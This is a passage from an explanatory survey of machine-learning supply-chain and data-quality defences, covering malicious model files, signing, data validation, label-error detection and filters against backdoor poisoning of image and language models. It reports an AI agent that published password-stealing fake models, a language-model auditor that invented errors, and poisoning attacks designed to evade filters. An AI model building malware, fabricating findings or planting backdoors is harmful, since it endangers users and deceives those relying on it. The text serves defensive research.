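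Publishing hashes also doesn't help if the download software doesn't check them. Two older face datasets included hashes from the start, but when Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each, only one script per dataset could check them.

### Model files that run code

Opening some model files can be enough to give an attacker control of the computer. The best-known format with this risk is pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and these can call almost any function on the computer, including one that runs system commands. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li et al., 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads.

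SafeTensors, a format Hugging Face released in 2022, avoids this danger by storing only the weight values. For older files, the machine-learning library PyTorch has a restricted loader that permits only a short list of approved functions. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% contained a model this loader would block. Some software turns the loader off to keep such models working.

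PickleBall works out which functions a harmless model needs by analysing the source code of the library that produced it. In its developers' tests, it blocked all 84 malicious models but loaded only 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones.

Repositories also scan uploaded files for malware. Many scanners check files against a list of dangerous functions, so they can miss functions that are unlisted or called indirectly. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) tested ten scanners and found that one new kind of malicious pickle file evaded them 63% of the time.

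Scanners also raise false alarms. Hugging Face's scanner marked parts of one language model as suspicious, though the model was harmless and had over a million downloads. Kellas and colleagues had to read the source code of the model's library to confirm that the model was safe, and few users will do that for every warning.

Moving away from pickle does not remove the risk, because attackers can use other parts of a model's folder. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. In the main campaign, the attackers hid a program for controlling Windows computers at the end of GGUF files. They later changed the chat template, which formats a user's message before the model receives it, so that the model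 would print a command for unpacking the program. The number of downloads doesn't show how many computers the attackers controlled, although the article's title refers to "victims".

Another attack did not need model weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports the security firm JFrog's finding that an AI agent published fake models to steal passwords and keys. The configuration file directed the user's software to malicious Python code. If the user had allowed code from the repository to run, this code ran before any weights were loaded. One repository contained no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. The company disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no evidence of a real victim.

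A signature on the weights alone would not reveal changes to a template or configuration file. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that signing and checking the whole release blocks an attack that relies on such changes, but that open model repositories rarely do this.

Düzgün's five models are about one repository in 650,000. At that base rate, even a scanner with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise about 3,300 false alarms and at most five correct ones. Users who don't need pickle files or code bundled with a model can refuse both.

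### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials lists what went into a product. For an AI model, it can include the base model, the datasets and the software libraries. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. If researchers discover a backdoor in a base model, a hospital with such lists can quickly find which of its systems use that model.

*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that a bill of materials gives no cryptographic proof of which repository distributed a file. Sigstore's log does not provide this proof either, because it records who signed a file but not where a user obtained it.

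A bill of materials can also be incomplete or false. Compression software, for example, often uses sample text to decide which weights need the most precision, but none of the specifications Liu and Tsai examined requires a record linking that sample to the finished file. Signing the bill of materials prevents others from altering it unnoticed and makes its author answerable for mistakes, but the author can still leave out a dataset.

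### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Users can verify a model's signature themselves by downloading it and NVIDIA's certificate.

Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and datasets, has prototyped automatic signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes how the prototype signs each model during upload with the uploader's Kaggle identity, then verifies the signature and displays the result. This takes publishers almost no effort. However, someone who steals a Kaggle account could presumably sign models with it too, so publishers would still need to watch the log.

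Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their changes with keys they manage themselves, but studies cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues found signatures on fewer than 2% of its models. The main Python package index dropped a similar option after few people used it and many of the signatures proved impossible to verify.

Checking signatures on models lags behind signing them. As of July 2026, according to Kliukovkin, verifying a model when a server downloads it is still a manual step. Red Hat distributes an add-on that checks models automatically, but only on servers that an administrator has marked for it. NVIDIA's announcement and OpenSSF's case study don't report how many users verify what they download. Probably only a small minority do, since so few models are signed and so little checking is automatic.

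### What a signature is worth

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that open models already have a serious supply-chain problem. They point to malware on model repositories, accounts that impersonate well-known companies, and an intern whom ByteDance reportedly fired in 2024 for interfering with a model's training. They also present the opposing view that other problems are more urgent, the tools are still changing too fast, and any workable solution would add too much overhead. Their timings largely refute the last objection. To limit disruption when tools change, they suggest that model repositories adopt signing first, before anyone builds it into machine-learning frameworks and other lower-level software.

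It is harder to decide whether signing deserves priority, because a signature identifies the publisher but gives no information about how the model behaves. Supporters of signing acknowledge this. Meiklejohn and colleagues write that users cannot learn from a signature alone what a model does or how its makers produced it, and CoSAI says that publishers still have to test their models.

The incidents of 2026 support the objection. The attackers published the malicious models from their own accounts, so they could have signed them all. A signature check would have helped people who thought they were getting a model from OpenAI, but not people willing to download from an unknown account. Pinning the hash of the first version of Düzgün's GGUF files would also have protected users from the altered chat template.

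Signing is still worth doing because it takes little effort and rules out tampering after the publisher signs the files. If the hospital has verified its base model and later finds a backdoor in those files, it knows the backdoor was there when the publisher signed them. It can then use the hash to find every other machine with the same file.

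## Automated checks for errors in a dataset

The hospital can sign a dataset in which every glucose value is wrong, and the signature will still be valid. To catch such errors, the hospital has to test the data itself. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) argues that errors in the input can cancel out any gain from faster or more accurate algorithms.

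### Unit tests for data

Programmers write unit tests, short programs that run after each change to check that the code still works. Schelter, Lange and colleagues (2018), in *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification*, describe Deequ, a tool from Amazon that does the same for data. Its users write rules, and the tool tests every new batch against them. For the hospital's records, the rules might be:

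- **Types:** glucose is a number, and the admission date is a date.
- **Missing values:** every record has a discharge note, and at least 95% have a body weight.
- **Ranges:** glucose is between 20 and 1,500 milligrams per decilitre.
- **Uniqueness:** no two records have the same admission number.
- **Relations between columns:** nobody leaves before the day of admission.
- **Earlier batches:** the number of records is close to the usual number.

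The range rule would catch the laboratory's switch to millimoles per litre, because an ordinary glucose value of 100 would arrive as 5.6. But none of these rules would detect a sorting bug that put each patient's note beside another patient's facts. Deequ can help by training a small model to predict one column from others and alerting users if the predictions get worse. In the developers' test, a model predicted the brands of fashion products from their names with an F1 score above 97% (F1 falls with both missed and false matches). The hospital could predict the ward from the text of the note, and the predictions would become much worse if the notes had moved down a row.

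Writing rules for hundreds of columns is tedious, so Deequ can suggest them from a sample. It proposes that a column with no missing values in the sample should never have any, and that a column with only a few distinct values should allow only those. Schelter and colleagues tested this on data about 5,180 Twitter users, generating rules from 10% of the records and checking them against the rest. All but two of the rules held. One required every user to have a different number of posts, which was true for only 64% of the remaining records. The other allowed only ten language codes, leaving out rare languages such as Turkish and Hungarian. The developers expect a person to review the suggestions before using them.

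Google's equivalent, TensorFlow Data Validation, calculates summary statistics for each new batch and compares them with a schema, a description of what the data should contain. When the tool reports an anomaly, TensorFlow (2018) advises developers either to fix the data or to update the schema if the change is legitimate. Updating the schema needs care, because a schema loosened to admit one bad batch will also admit later batches with the same error.

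Users decide whether a failed rule blocks a batch. In Deequ, a failed rule produces either a warning or an error, and a team can set its system to stop publishing data after an error. In the developers' example, a check compares the size of a new batch with the average size of earlier ones. It gives a warning if the difference is more than three standard deviations (a measure of how much the size usually varies) and an error if it is more than four.

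Deequ is still in use as the basis of AWS Glue Data Quality, a managed service, according to a March 2023 notice on AWS's *Test data quality at scale with Deequ*. The NSA recommends checking a dataset before storing it and again whenever new data or user feedback goes into the model.

### When miles become kilometres

Suppose another feed gives the distance in miles from each patient's home to the hospital. Doctors usually book an in-person check-up for patients who live within 20 miles and a phone call for everyone else, and the model has learned this from their notes. The supplier then switches to kilometres without telling anyone, so a surgical patient who lives 15 miles away now has a recorded distance of 24. The model drafts a note for a phone call, the doctor signs it, and nobody sees that the patient's wound is infected.

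The hospital's rules allow any distance from 0 to 200. Its most distant patient lives 90 miles away, which becomes 145 when converted to kilometres, so every record passes. The values are still numbers, and none is missing. The hospital has removed home addresses for privacy, so no rule can check the distances by recalculating them.

A comparison with earlier batches does catch the switch. Suppose each weekly batch covers 400 patients, and their distances average 12 miles with a standard deviation of 10 miles. By chance alone, the weekly average varies with a standard deviation of 10/√400, or 0.5 miles. After the switch, the average is 19.3, which is almost 15 standard deviations too high. With the limits from the Deequ example, the hospital would block the batch.

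If only one of the hospital's ten clinics switches, the overall average rises to 12.7. This rise is 1.5 standard deviations, too small to trigger a warning, so the hospital would have to check each clinic separately. With 40 patients a week from the affected clinic, the standard deviation of its average is about 1.6, so a rise of 7.3 is 4.6 standard deviations and triggers an error. Deequ can group data in this way. Its developers used the feature to monitor each Reddit discussion board separately and found sudden rises in controversial posts, which they traced to trolling.

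More comparisons also mean more false alarms. If a hospital makes 200 independent comparisons per batch and the figures follow a normal distribution, a limit of three standard deviations will produce a false warning in about every second batch. A limit of four reduces this to about one in 80, but it will miss smaller errors.

### Finding wrong labels

Rules about ranges and averages can't show that somebody marked an urgent referral letter as routine. A common method for finding such errors is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, set out as follows:

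1. Split the data into parts, four in their experiments. For each part, train a model on the others and have it estimate how probable each label is for every example. No example then gets its estimate from a model that has already seen its label.
2. Set a threshold for each label. For label *j*, the threshold *t*ⱼ is the average probability that the model gives to *j* among the examples that people labelled *j*.
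3. Find the labels whose probability reaches their threshold for a given example. If there are several, take the most probable. If the result differs from the given label, count the example as a suspected error.
4. Rank the suspects by the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label. People review the lowest scores first.

Here is the method on eight invented letters:

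| Letter | Given label | Probability urgent | Probability routine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Urgent | 0.90 | 0.10 | Agrees |
| B | Urgent | 0.80 | 0.20 | Agrees |
| C | Urgent | 0.40 | 0.60 | Undecided |
| D | Urgent | 0.10 | 0.90 | Suspected error |
| E | Routine | 0.05 | 0.95 | Agrees |
| F | Routine | 0.10 | 0.90 | Agrees |
| G | Routine | 0.15 | 0.85 | Agrees |
| H | Routine | 0.70 | 0.30 | Suspected error |

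The threshold for "urgent" is the average of 0.90, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.10, which is 0.55. The threshold for "routine" is 0.75. Letter D's 0.90 probability of being routine and letter H's 0.70 probability of being urgent exceed these thresholds, so both letters go to a reviewer. D comes first because its score is −0.80 and H's is −0.40. The thresholds keep letter C from being flagged. The model rates it more likely routine than urgent, but its 0.60 probability of being routine is below 0.75. Separate thresholds also help when a model tends to be more confident about one label than another.

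People reject about half of the errors that the method suggests. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied it to ten well-known datasets and showed the suspects to paid online workers, five for each example. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the suspects, but the share varied greatly, as these five datasets show:

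| Dataset | Content | Suspects checked | Confirmed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15 (15%) |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 275 | 54 (20%) |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 5,440 | 2,916 (54%) |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 725 (55%) |
| AudioSet | Sound recordings | 307 | 275 (90%) |

These figures don't include a detection rate because the workers saw only the examples the method flagged, so nobody counted the errors it missed. Many of the wrongly flagged examples were correct but unusual, such as an aeroplane photographed from inside its cockpit. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also reports a mismatch on CIFAR-10 between the errors confident learning suggests and those people recognise.

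Developers often test methods for finding wrong labels by changing labels at random, which makes the task too easy. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) presents a newer detector. On food photographs with 40% of the labels changed at random, the detector ranked a wrong label as more suspicious than a correct one 98% of the time. On food photographs with natural errors in labels from the web, it did so 88% of the time.

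Confident learning works worst when many labels are wrong in the same way. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, studied a standard collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories. Seven volunteers looked at every page over about two years and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Of the pages labelled as letters, 31% were mislabelled, and most of those the team could relabel were memos. A model trained on these labels learns to classify such memos as letters, so it confidently predicts the wrong label.

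The collection also includes pages that contain only a notice that an image is not available online. Most of them are labeled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 models on the original labels, and every one classified all 54 such pages in the test set as advertisements. None of the 54 fits any of the 16 categories, but 43 were labeled "advertisement". Because the models agreed with those 43 labels, comparing predictions with labels would not have brought the errors to a reviewer's attention.

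Checking a random sample by hand avoids this problem with much less effort. The same group had earlier checked 16,000 pages and estimated an error rate of 8.1%, compared with 9.0% in the full review using the same definition. A sample can be used to estimate how many labels are wrong, but it doesn't identify the wrong labels outside the sample.

### Exact copies and near-copies

If a data export accidentally includes one patient's record 50 times, the model trains on it 50 times and may reproduce it word for word. Exact copies are easy to find because they have the same hash. But a single extra space changes the hash, so finding near-copies requires a different method.

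A standard way to measure the similarity of two text documents is to split each into overlapping runs of, say, five words, then divide the number of runs they share by the number of distinct runs across both. A 100-word note has 96 such runs. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions share 91 of 101 distinct runs, a similarity of about 90%. Comparing every pair of documents in a large collection this way would take too long, so a technique called MinHash reduces each document to a short list of numbers. The share of numbers that match between two lists approximates the similarity of the documents. Software can then group documents with matching numbers and compare only those within the same group.

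Duplicates are harder to find among scanned pages, because two scans of the same page can differ in almost every pixel. Larson and Leach used a neural network to describe each page as a list of 512 numbers, then used these lists to find the ten training pages most similar to each test page. They counted a pair as duplicates only if it had at least 100 matching visual details and sufficiently similar text. On 1,472 pairs they had judged by hand, the method found 83% of the true matches and produced no false matches. But they used the same pairs to choose the limits, so the method may do less well on new ones. It found a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data for 35% of the test pages, which makes accuracy scores on that test set hard to trust.

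What counts as a duplicate depends on the purpose of the dataset. Larson and Leach counted copies of the same form as duplicates even when different people had filled them in, because their models only had to recognise the type of document. The hospital's notes after routine cataract operations may be just as similar, but each one describes a different patient. If the hospital deleted all but one, the model would treat a common operation as rare.

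### Language models as auditors

A language model can read for meaning, so it could in principle detect that a note contradicts the patient's record. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, tested this by planting errors in academic papers and asking Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. Each paper had one misspelling, one reversed claim (such as "fragile" in place of "robust") and one absurd phrase. In the first 12 papers, the model found 21 of 36 errors. It caught 75% of the absurd phrases but only half of the misspellings and half of the reversed claims. A corrupted medical record is more likely to contain a reversed claim than an absurd phrase.

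In the remaining 48 papers, the model found only 4 of 144 errors. It also invented others, including a "telepathic squirrel" that was in none of the papers, and gave page numbers for them. Parekh and colleagues blame the larger workload, but the model received these papers in groups of eight, and it had found 71% of the errors in an earlier group of seven. It had to fetch the papers from web addresses and may have failed to open them, which the researchers acknowledge they can't rule out. In either case, a program can reject invented findings by checking that each quoted phrase appears in the document, but this check won't find the errors that the model missed.

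Parekh and colleagues also cite two larger tests from 2025. In one, the best model found 64% of the inconsistencies that experts had inserted into long technical documents. In the other, which used 83 published papers with errors serious enough for a correction or retraction, no model found more than 21.1% of the errors or was right in more than 6.1% of its reports. Models have improved a great deal since then, so current ones would probably do better.

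Other projects use models to select labels for rechecking. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. The method flagged 450 of the 8,552 pairs in the test portion. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors, but at least two of three language models agreed on only 118, and all three agreed on 38. The error count therefore depends heavily on which model checks the flagged pairs and how many models must agree.

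In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a model trained to recognise phishing made confident predictions that contradicted the labels of 18% of 54,743 emails. The share ranged from 1% in one collection to 22% in another. Nobody checked these emails by hand, so it is unclear how many of the mismatches were labelling errors rather than model errors.

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) covers two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas. Human reviewers found errors in about 42% of the items they examined. The project then used language models to direct reviewers to the items most likely to be wrong, which substantially reduced the effort of review while keeping people in charge of the corrections.

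Having a model read a dataset can cost much less than having people check the errors it reports. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, reading the 260-billion-token corpus from the 250-document experiment once would cost $26,000. If documents averaged 1,680 tokens, the corpus would contain about 155 million of them. A model that wrongly flagged 1% would send about 1.5 million good documents to human reviewers, which at one minute each is about 13 years of full-time work for one person. At the same error rate, the hospital's 5,000 records would produce only 50 false alarms, which a doctor could check in an afternoon.

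### Rare patients and ordinary-looking attacks

All of these tests flag records that differ from the rest or from what somebody expected, but some correct records differ too. In a severe diabetic emergency, a patient's glucose can exceed 1,000 milligrams per decilitre. If the hospital had set its upper limit at 600 and deleted every record above it, the model would have been trained without any notes about the patients for whom a mistake is most dangerous.

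There is little direct evidence of who is harmed by such deletions, but the Twitter example suggests how harm could occur. The suggested rule accepted 99.1% of the users outside the sample. Some of the failures revealed a real problem, since the data contained both "en-gb" and "en-GB" for British English. Others were valid codes for less common languages. A company that deleted every failing record would remove Turkish and Hungarian speakers from the dataset while keeping nearly all the English speakers. A model trained on the remaining data might serve the excluded groups badly, but this would barely affect its average accuracy because they make up less than 1% of users.

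It is safer to set failing records aside until somebody has compared them with the original source. The hospital can also count each rule's rejections by age, language and diagnosis. If a rule rejects one group's records far more often than others', there is a problem with either that group's data or the rule.

A careful attacker, by contrast, tries to make bad records look ordinary. The 60 poisoned records from the earlier example have plausible glucose values, valid dates and unique admission numbers. They make up 1.2% of the dataset, so they barely affect its averages. Deequ is also free to download, so an attacker who can guess the hospital's rules can test the poisoned records against them before submitting any. Confident learning may miss the records too. If they are spread evenly over four parts of the data, each model trains on 45 of them before it is used to check the other 15, and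 it may have begun to learn the attacker's rule. Finding such records takes tests designed for deliberate poisoning.

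## Finding and limiting deliberately poisoned examples

An attacker can make a poisoned record look ordinary, but the record still has to change how the model behaves. Many tests for deliberate poisoning therefore run the suspect data through a model, often one trained on that data, and look for examples with an unusual effect on the model.

### Spectral signatures

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called a representation. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that poisoned images often stand apart from clean ones in the later layers, even if the trigger is a single pixel. The trigger is enough to predict the label, so training gives it a strong internal signal. On the raw pixels, the same method could not detect the poison. It works as follows:

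1. Train a model on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. For each label, collect the representations of all the examples with that label and subtract their average from each one.
3. Find the direction *v* along which the results vary most.
4. Give each example the score *τ*ᵢ = ((*R*(*x*ᵢ) − *R̂*) · *v*)², where *R*(*x*ᵢ) is the representation of example *i* and *R̂* is the average. This is the squared distance from the average along *v*.
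5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples expected, and train a new model on the rest.

Suppose five of the hospital's referral letters have the label "routine", each representation has only two numbers, and letter 5 contains the attacker's code:

| Letter | Representation | After subtracting the average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
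| 1 | (1, 2) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 4) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| 3 | (2, 3) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 3) | (−2, 0) | 4 |
| 5 | (6, 3) | (4, 0) | 16 |

The average is (2, 3). The first number varies much more than the second, and the two are uncorrelated, so *v* points along the first number and the score is its square. Letter 5 clearly stands out. A defender who expects one poisoned letter would remove 1.5 letters, rounded up to two, and would also lose letter 4, which is clean.

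Tran and colleagues also proved that the method will separate nearly all of the poison if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6*σ*²/*ε*, where *ε* is the poisoned share and *σ*² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. The required distance grows as the poison gets rarer. It is about 11*σ* at 5% poison and about 1,900*σ* at 0.00016%, the share in the largest corpus of the 250-document experiment. The method can still work at shorter distances, but without this guarantee.

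### Image filters and the attacks designed to beat them

The early experiments used image classifiers, mostly on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small training photographs for each of ten labels. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small mark. In their main results, the trained models then gave the attacker's label to between 74% and nearly 100% of marked test images. The filter usually removed all but a few of the poisoned images, though one run left 57 of 250. After retraining, the attack's success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a model trained without poisoned images.

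*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) looks for poisoned examples by comparing the features that lead a network to each label. For example, the network may label both a poisoned photograph of a plane and a real photograph of a bird as "bird", but it uses different features to do so. The method takes each example's representation in the last hidden layer, compresses it to a few dimensions, and sorts each label's examples into two groups of similar points. The sorting always produces two groups, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, so the defender needs a further test to decide whether one of them is poisoned.

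Both methods rely on poison forming a separate group. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, designed two attacks to avoid this. In general terms, they chose the poisoned examples so that the model could not rely on the trigger alone and had to process those images more like ordinary ones. They then tested four filters, including the newer SCAn and SPECTRE, on these attacks and six existing ones, with 150 mislabelled images in each:

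| Filter | Poison removed, six existing attacks | Poison removed, two new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 10–13% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 0–7% |

SPECTRE did well against the six existing attacks, wrongly removing only 0.2% of clean images. But against the new attacks, the backdoors still worked 69% and 95% of the time after filtering with SPECTRE and retraining. Spectral signatures wrongly removed about 4% of clean images in most tests, and 15% when the dataset contained no poison.

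Evading the filters had drawbacks for the attacker too. One of the new attacks worked on 76.5% of test images before any filtering, compared with 89% for the simpler attack it was based on. Both also became much easier to detect when the number of mislabelled images rose to 1,000.

Defenders responded by changing how they train the model. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) proposes confusion training, in which the defender trains a model on the suspect data together with a small trusted set that the defender has deliberately mislabeled. The wrong labels keep the model from learning ordinary features, but it can still learn to link the trigger to the attacker's label. If the model still predicts an example's given label, that example is suspicious. The method withstood several attacks designed against it, which is better evidence than a perfect score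 on attacks that predate it.

### Tracing a bad output to its source

Training-data attribution is a way to look for the training examples that caused a particular output. For example, if a doctor notices that the hospital's model left out a necessary appointment, investigators could use it to look for the examples that caused the omission.

A simple version compares gradients. An example's gradient is the direction of weight change that increases the model's error on that example fastest. One training step on example *z* changes the weights by −*ηg*_z, where *η* is the learning rate and *g*_z is the gradient for *z*. To a first approximation, this changes the model's error on the bad output *q* by −*ηg*_z · *g*_q, where *g*_q is the gradient for *q*. If *g*_z · *g*_q is large and positive, training on *z* made the bad output more likely. When training examples are ranked by this product,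 the poisoned records with the made-up code should be near the top. Influence functions, a more elaborate method, also estimate how the rest of the training data would have compensated if *z* had been missing.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested attribution on three language models, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned. Methods based on ordinary gradients did poorly because the poisoned and clean examples were so similar. A method based on gradients of the model's internal representations reached nearly 100% precision, meaning almost every example it flagged was poisoned.

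This kind of search can start only after someone has seen the bad behaviour, so it is better suited to investigating an incident than to screening data before training. It also takes a lot of computation. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) says that this limits attribution on larger models, although comparing gradients takes less computation than most alternatives. The estimates can be wrong, too. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which the estimates only weakly matched the real effect of removing or reweighting examples. A hospital that deletes the records with the highest scores should therefore retrain the model and check that the behaviour has gone.

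### Filters for language-model data

The simplest filters flag strange text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) examines poison hidden in training data advertised as improving benchmark scores. One of its tests used a small language model to measure each input's perplexity, or how unpredictable the text was. With the limit set to flag at most 5% of clean examples, the filter caught 2.8% of the poison in one dataset and none in another. The poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text.

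A second filter flagged examples whose answers the model still predicted badly after two rounds of fine-tuning. It ranked the examples almost exactly backwards, because the model had learned the poisoned answers better than the clean ones. Flagging the best-predicted examples instead would have caught nearly all the poisoned ones here, but a defender can't know in advance whether the model will predict an attacker's examples well or badly.

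*Phantom Transfer* compares two other filters. One looks for unusually frequent words, and the other uses a language model, GPT-5.1-mini, to judge the examples. Both caught every example of a standard backdoor whose trigger was an odd made-up word. They did little better than chance against covert poison in fine-tuning sets based on a collection of 52,000 examples, flagging about as many poisoned examples as they flagged in clean data. The poisoned examples were ordinary questions with short answers that never openly mentioned the attack's target, yet models trained on them came to favour it. Even a judge given a full description of the attack caught no more than 5.8% of the poisoned examples.

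GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 56% of answers after training on data filtered by that judge, compared with 50% when a tenth of the examples were removed at random. Spectral signatures and activation clustering also failed to stop the attack. However, every example in these datasets was poisoned, so there was no clean majority to compare the poisoned examples with. The attack depends on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, so it is more dangerous to a hospital that buys a whole fine-tuning set from one supplier than to a developer with a few bad pages in a web crawl.

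The best recent results come from analysing gradients. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) computes how each example would change the final layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. It measures the strength of the 16 main directions of this change, *σ*₁ to *σ*₁₆, and converts them to shares *p*ⱼ = *σ*ⱼ/Σ*σ*. The score is −Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ / log 16, which is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all are equally strong. Poisoned examples tend to score higher, probably because they train the model on the trigger as well as the ordinary task.

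In tests on four question-answering datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 examples, with four kinds of trigger, the filter found every poisoned example. It also did so when the poisoned share was as low as 1% or as high as 90%. On clean data it wrongly removed 2.8% of examples on average, but 10.6% in the worst dataset. Two filters based on clustering wrongly removed 21% and 27%. Filtering took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, or 99 to 209 seconds per dataset.

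| Filter | Poison | Detection rate | Clean examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Hidden in benchmark-related data | 0–2.8% | Up to 5% |
| Word frequency | Odd trigger word | 100% | 0% |
| Word frequency | Covert | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% |
| Language-model judge | Odd trigger word | 100% | 6.0% |
| Language-model judge | Covert | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |
| Gradient spread | Four triggers that add a link | 100% | 2.8% |

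The gradient filter in the last row might still miss covert poison. All four attacks taught the model to add the same malicious link to its answers, a far more obvious change than a missing appointment. The filter also found all the poison in an attack that Zhao and colleagues designed to evade it, but they kept the same trigger and link, so an outsider with more freedom might do better.

### Searching a billion documents for 250

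If a developer has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, a filter with a false-positive rate of 0.1% will flag about a million clean documents. Even if it also catches all 250 poisoned ones, only about one flagged document in 4,000 will be poisoned. The gradient filter, with an average false-positive rate of 2.8%, would flag about 28 million clean documents.

Discarding all the documents the filter flags may do little harm if they number a million out of a billion, unless they come mostly from one rare language or subject. Having people review them all would again take years of work.

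For automatic discarding, the detection rate matters more. In the 250-document experiment, 250 poisoned documents produced a backdoor and 100 did not, so catching 60% of the 250 would have been enough to prevent it. An attacker who expects a filter can add more documents, but even a filter that misses some poison can make the attack much harder. Getting 250 documents past a filter with detection rate *d* takes about 250/(1 − *d*) documents, which is 625 at 60% and 25,000 at 99%.

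It is unclear whether the method works at all on pretraining data, because Zhao and colleagues tested it only on fine-tuning. Computing time is probably a smaller obstacle. At 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, checking a billion examples would take one graphics card 230 to 580 days, or 1,000 cards less than 14 hours. Web documents are usually longer than the short questions and answers used in the test, so the real figure would be higher, but still small compared with the computing time needed to train a leading model.

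### Voting among separately trained models

A defender can also limit the damage without finding the poison. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data into separate parts, train one model on each, and let the models vote on every answer. A hash of each example determines which part it goes into, so adding or removing one example does not move any of the others. The change affects only one model and therefore at most one vote per answer.

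Moving one vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two. If the winning answer has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up has *n*₂, the result survives any

*r* = ⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂)/2⌋

additions or removals, where the brackets mean rounding down. With 150 votes against 100, this gives 25. After 25 changes the vote could be tied at 125 each, so if the tie-breaking rule favours the runner-up, the result is sure to survive only 24. Altering an existing example counts as one removal and one addition, because the altered version may land in a different part. The answer is therefore guaranteed against only 12 altered examples.

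The guarantee holds however cleverly the attacker chooses the poison, but it costs accuracy because each model sees so little data. These are Levine and Feizi's results on the handwritten digits of MNIST and on CIFAR-10:

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy | Changes that half the test images survive | Total training time on one card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
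| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |

An ordinary network in Tran and colleagues' experiments reached about 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Using more models allows wider margins in principle, but with 250 models, each is so inaccurate that the guarantee weakens. Training need not take much more computation than usual, since each example goes to only one model, but answering a question takes more because every model has to process it.

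The trade-off is much better if the defender trusts the images and suspects only the labels, because every model can then learn from all the images. On CIFAR-10, 250 models together reached 90.3% accuracy, and the predictions for half the test images withstood 124 changed labels.

Later work has improved the guarantee. For instance, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example in several models in a controlled way. Better voting schemes may not add much more. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, partitioning and voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the models learn from as few examples as possible. Further progress would then have to come from models that need less data.

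Voting on free text is harder than voting on labels because two models can split the vote by giving the same advice in different words, and because changing one token alters the context for every later token. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, therefore distinguish a guarantee that the output won't change from a guarantee that an attacker can't cause a particular harmful output. The second is often more useful, since a harmless change of wording doesn't violate it.

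Researchers fine-tuned 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model, each on 100 of 50,000 examples, and had the copies vote on the right software tool for a request. The vote was correct 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. In the median test case, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples to make the system choose another tool. On a single graphics card, the time per answer rose from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running the copies in parallel would reduce that time but require much more hardware.

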